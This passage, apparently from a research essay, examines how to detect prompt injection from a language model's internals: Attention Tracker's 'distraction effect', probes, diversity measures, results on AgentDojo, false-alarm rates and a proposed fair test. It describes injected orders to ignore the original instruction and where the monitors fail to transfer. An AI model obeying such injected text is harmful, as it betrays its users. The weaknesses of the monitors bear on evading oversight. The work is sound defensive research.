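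A diversity measure with a fixed formula has no weights to fit to a dataset, so it might transfer better. But diversity also varies between ordinary genres, so a threshold chosen on emails could fail on computer code.

### The distraction effect

Attention is another simple signal. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that certain heads attend to the original instruction when a prompt is clean, but shift their attention to the injected instruction when there is one. They call this shift the distraction effect. The more often a type of attack succeeded, the less attention the original instruction received.

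To find the heads, they asked GPT-4 for 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by appending an order to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For every head, they measured how much attention the last token paid to the original instruction, and kept the head if

mean on clean prompts − 4 standard deviations > mean on attacked prompts + 4 standard deviations

where each standard deviation comes from the same set of prompts as the mean beside it. In Llama 3 8B, only 0.3% of heads passed, which is about three of 1,024. The detector averages these heads' attention to the instruction into a focus score and raises an alarm when the score is low. Its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 in five models and two collections of attacks. With all the heads of Llama 3 included, the score on one collection fell from 0.986 to 0.821.

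The focus score measures where attention goes, and attention can move without becoming more concentrated. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.4 and 0.4 to two words of the user's instruction and 0.1 and 0.1 to two words of a retrieved email. An attack that swaps the weights cuts the instruction's share of attention from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the attention entropy at 1.19 nats. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the entropy of attention and the amount that reaches the instruction as separate quantities.

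Output confidence can't replace representational diversity as a sign of steering. In *IterInject* (2026), a model's predictions were confident both when injections succeeded and when they failed, and less confident when injections partly succeeded.

Activation steering also shifts attention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that as a steering vector grew stronger, the last token of the prompt attended less to the first token and more to the steered tokens. The trend was similar for the concepts the model detected best and worst, so attention can shift towards steered tokens even when the model does not report the steering.

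### Agents and newer models

Hung and colleagues argued that the heads they found work across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on the same five models and chose the heads with the same kind of synthetic sentences. They reproduced the original result on short prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.97. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the tool results of simulated agents, the average was 0.57. On two other benchmarks for agents and email assistants, the averages were 0.72 and 0.89.

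Attention Tracker's weak performance on AgentDojo seems to be partly due to how the heads themselves behave. In a small Qwen model, 41.7% of heads paid more attention to the user's instruction under attack on AgentDojo, the opposite of the distraction effect. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards such heads, and choosing heads on AgentDojo itself raised its average only to 0.62. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier that could give any head a positive or negative weight, which reached 0.94. Its weights for AgentDojo were almost perpendicular to those for the other datasets (cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.17), so different heads carried the signal. These AgentDojo results come from only 51 samples, and about a quarter of the heads did not have a stable sign when the researchers resampled the data.

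Thresholds did not transfer from short prompts to AgentDojo either. Clean inputs had clearly higher focus scores than attacked ones on short prompts, but the two ranges largely overlapped on AgentDojo, where inputs are much longer. Hung and colleagues had found that lengthening the data hardly affected the score. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that the structure of agents' inputs matters as well as their length.

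Classifying activations by their position rather than their diversity did not solve the transfer problem. When Kawasaki and Lee trained linear classifiers on the last layer's activations from one dataset and tested them on another, the average AUROC was 0.58. In the same comparison, Attention Tracker averaged 0.75 and Kawasaki and Lee's own attention classifier averaged 0.79.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, moved to newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They gave each model 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same template, and separated the attacks the model obeyed from those that failed. Besides Attention Tracker, they adapted four other methods:

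- PIShield is a linear classifier for the presence of an injection, which reads the last token of the prompt.
- The exposure probe is a similar classifier from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), designed to tell whether an agent has just read an injection.
- The role probe measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system instruction inside the model.
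- J-Lens translates activations into words, and a classifier looks for words related to attacks.

The table shows the AUROC of each method against the harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, failed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
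| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The distraction effect therefore still appears in newer models, mainly when attacks succeed. PIShield shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because blatant injections are easy both to recognise and to refuse. But the exposure probe was better at detecting obeyed attacks, even though its training labels also recorded only whether an injection was present, which complicates this explanation.

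The comparison between obeyed and failed attacks has a possible confound. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded. The added text presented the injected instruction as authoritative and could attract attention by itself. The strengthened versions make up 41% of the obeyed attacks on Gemma but only 7% of those on Qwen. Since Attention Tracker's advantage on obeyed attacks is about the same in both models (0.251 and 0.259), the added text is probably not the main reason for it.

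Gupta and Tembey did not set any alarm thresholds, so their results don't show whether one would carry over. They also chose the heads separately for each model, which is unavoidable because a head in one model has no counterpart in another.

A diversity monitor would probably also depend on the outcome. Given the middle-layer dispersion that Fay and colleagues measured, a low-diversity alarm would resemble PIShield more than Attention Tracker.

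### False alarms when attacks are rare

AUROC weights attacked and clean prompts equally, but real traffic is mostly clean. Suppose again that attackers steer 1 input in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of them but also falsely flags 5% of clean inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.9% of its alarms are real.

The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates, including those that Li, Fan and Zhuang measured for their linear classifiers at 95% detection.

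| Case | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 1.9% |
| Linear classifier, banners | 0.5% | 16% |
| Linear classifier, page text | 74.8% | 0.13% |
| Linear classifier, tool output | 84.2% | 0.11% |
| Rate needed for half the alarms to be real | 0.095% | 50% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.998 can therefore still be wrong in five out of six alarms. This figure is uncertain, because the 0.5% false-alarm rate corresponds to about one false alarm in 200 clean screenshots, and its 95% interval extends to 2.3%. At 2.3%, only 4% of alarms would be real. Showing with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.095% would require about 3,200 independent clean prompts with no false alarms.

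False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because a monitor checks every step. If the steps were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per step would interrupt 64% of harmless 20-step tasks.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the best text-based detector changed with the type of test data and with the threshold. They argue that researchers should compare detectors at low false-alarm rates instead of relying on overall ranking scores.

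A weak signal can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the main detector's. Suppose we apply a diversity measure to the alarms from the detector in the worked example, and diversity is low for 40% of the real attacks and 10% of the false alarms. Keeping only the low-diversity cases leaves 38 real attacks and about 500 false alarms, which raises the share of real alarms from 1.9% to 7.1% but discards 57 attacks that the detector had caught. If diversity were low equally often in both groups, the second step would discard attacks without raising that share. The specificity premise therefore depends on how diversity differs between attacked and clean prompts that get similar scores from the other detectors.

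### A fair test

A fair test would make three versions of the same user request and retrieved text, each with a different passage inserted at the same point. One passage would contain a malicious instruction, another a harmless instruction, and the third an ordinary sentence. The passages should be on the same topic and equal in length, because small clouds bias the estimates and length alone can reveal an attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang separated injected from clean text perfectly with four simple numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version.

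The passages should also be equally surprising to the model, since intrinsic dimension often varies with surprisal. Simplifying the wording of one version could make their surprisal differ. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), the more complex construction had the higher average surprisal in every comparison.

The best place to measure a token cloud is the text after the inserted passage, because its words are the same in every version. Any difference in diversity there must come from what the model carried over from the passage. This closing text should be several hundred tokens long to give the estimators enough points.

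Researchers should then sort the attacks into obeyed, refused and ignored. Gupta and Tembey's "failed" category combines refused and ignored attacks, which Fay and colleagues found to have opposite effects on dispersion. One sampled answer is not a reliable label, so researchers should use a prompt's activations to predict the share of sampled answers that obey the attack.

The test also needs harmless prompts that should leave the model few sensible continuations even though nobody is steering it. Examples are a demand for a yes or no, a request for a fixed data format and an easy question. The table shows what the hypothesis predicts for each condition, relative to the ordinary sentence.

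| Condition | What the model does | Predicted change in diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | Obeys it | Clear fall |
| Malicious instruction | Refuses or ignores it | Little or no fall |
| Harmless instruction of equal length | Follows it or carries on with the request | Little or no fall |
| Strict format or easy question | Answers as asked | Smaller fall than for an obeyed attack |

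The researchers should commit to these signs in advance, along with the formula, the layer, the centring and the treatment of oversized tokens. Five measures in 32 layers with two kinds of cloud give 320 possible tests. If attacks had no effect, about 16 of these would still be significant at the 5% level. The sign is easy to report clearly. For example, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) divides each attention entropy by the maximum possible at that position, then always subtracts the clean value from the perturbed one, so that a positive number means more diffuse attention.

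Researchers should hold out whole datasets, attack types and models from development. They may need to remeasure the mean and standard deviation of diversity on clean prompts for each new model, because baselines differ. The predicted direction of the change in diversity should stay the same, and so should the alarm threshold, expressed in standard deviations from the clean mean. If they have to choose the threshold again using attacks on the new model, it is not portable.

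Finally, researchers need to test whether diversity adds anything to the simpler signals on the same prompts. They can fit one detector to prompt length, predictive entropy, the focus score and a linear classifier's output, then add diversity and measure the improvement. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows why the improvement needs a confidence interval. In a study of models' sensitivity to misleading physics shortcuts, adding activations to a detector built on other signals raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. With 135 groups of questions, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so even a gain of this size could be due to chance.

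### Results for and against the hypothesis

The hypothesis would be best supported if diversity fell more for obeyed injections than for refused or ignored ones, and more than for matched harmless instructions and strict formats. These differences would have to appear in the predicted direction for new attacks and new models. Adding diversity to the simpler signals should also catch more attacks at a false-alarm rate of around 0.1%, with an interval for the gain that excludes zero. Even this result would support only the concentration and specificity premises. A researcher would still need separate evidence that the narrowed model had stopped weighing alternatives, for example that it no longer responded to good counter-evidence.

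If diversity rose when the model obeyed an injection, that would count directly against the concentration premise. So would a fall that disappeared once the prompts were matched for length and surprisal. If diversity fell just as much when a user asked for a yes or no, the premise could still be true, but lower diversity would not be specific to injections.

If diversity fell only when the model refused an injection, developers would have a possible sign of refusal, but the result would contradict the idea that narrowing marks a captured model. If diversity fell as predicted but added nothing to a linear classifier and the focus score, the effect would be real, but a monitor would not need to measure it. With few test prompts, the interval for the added value may include both zero and a useful gain, in which case the study would not show whether measuring diversity improves detection.
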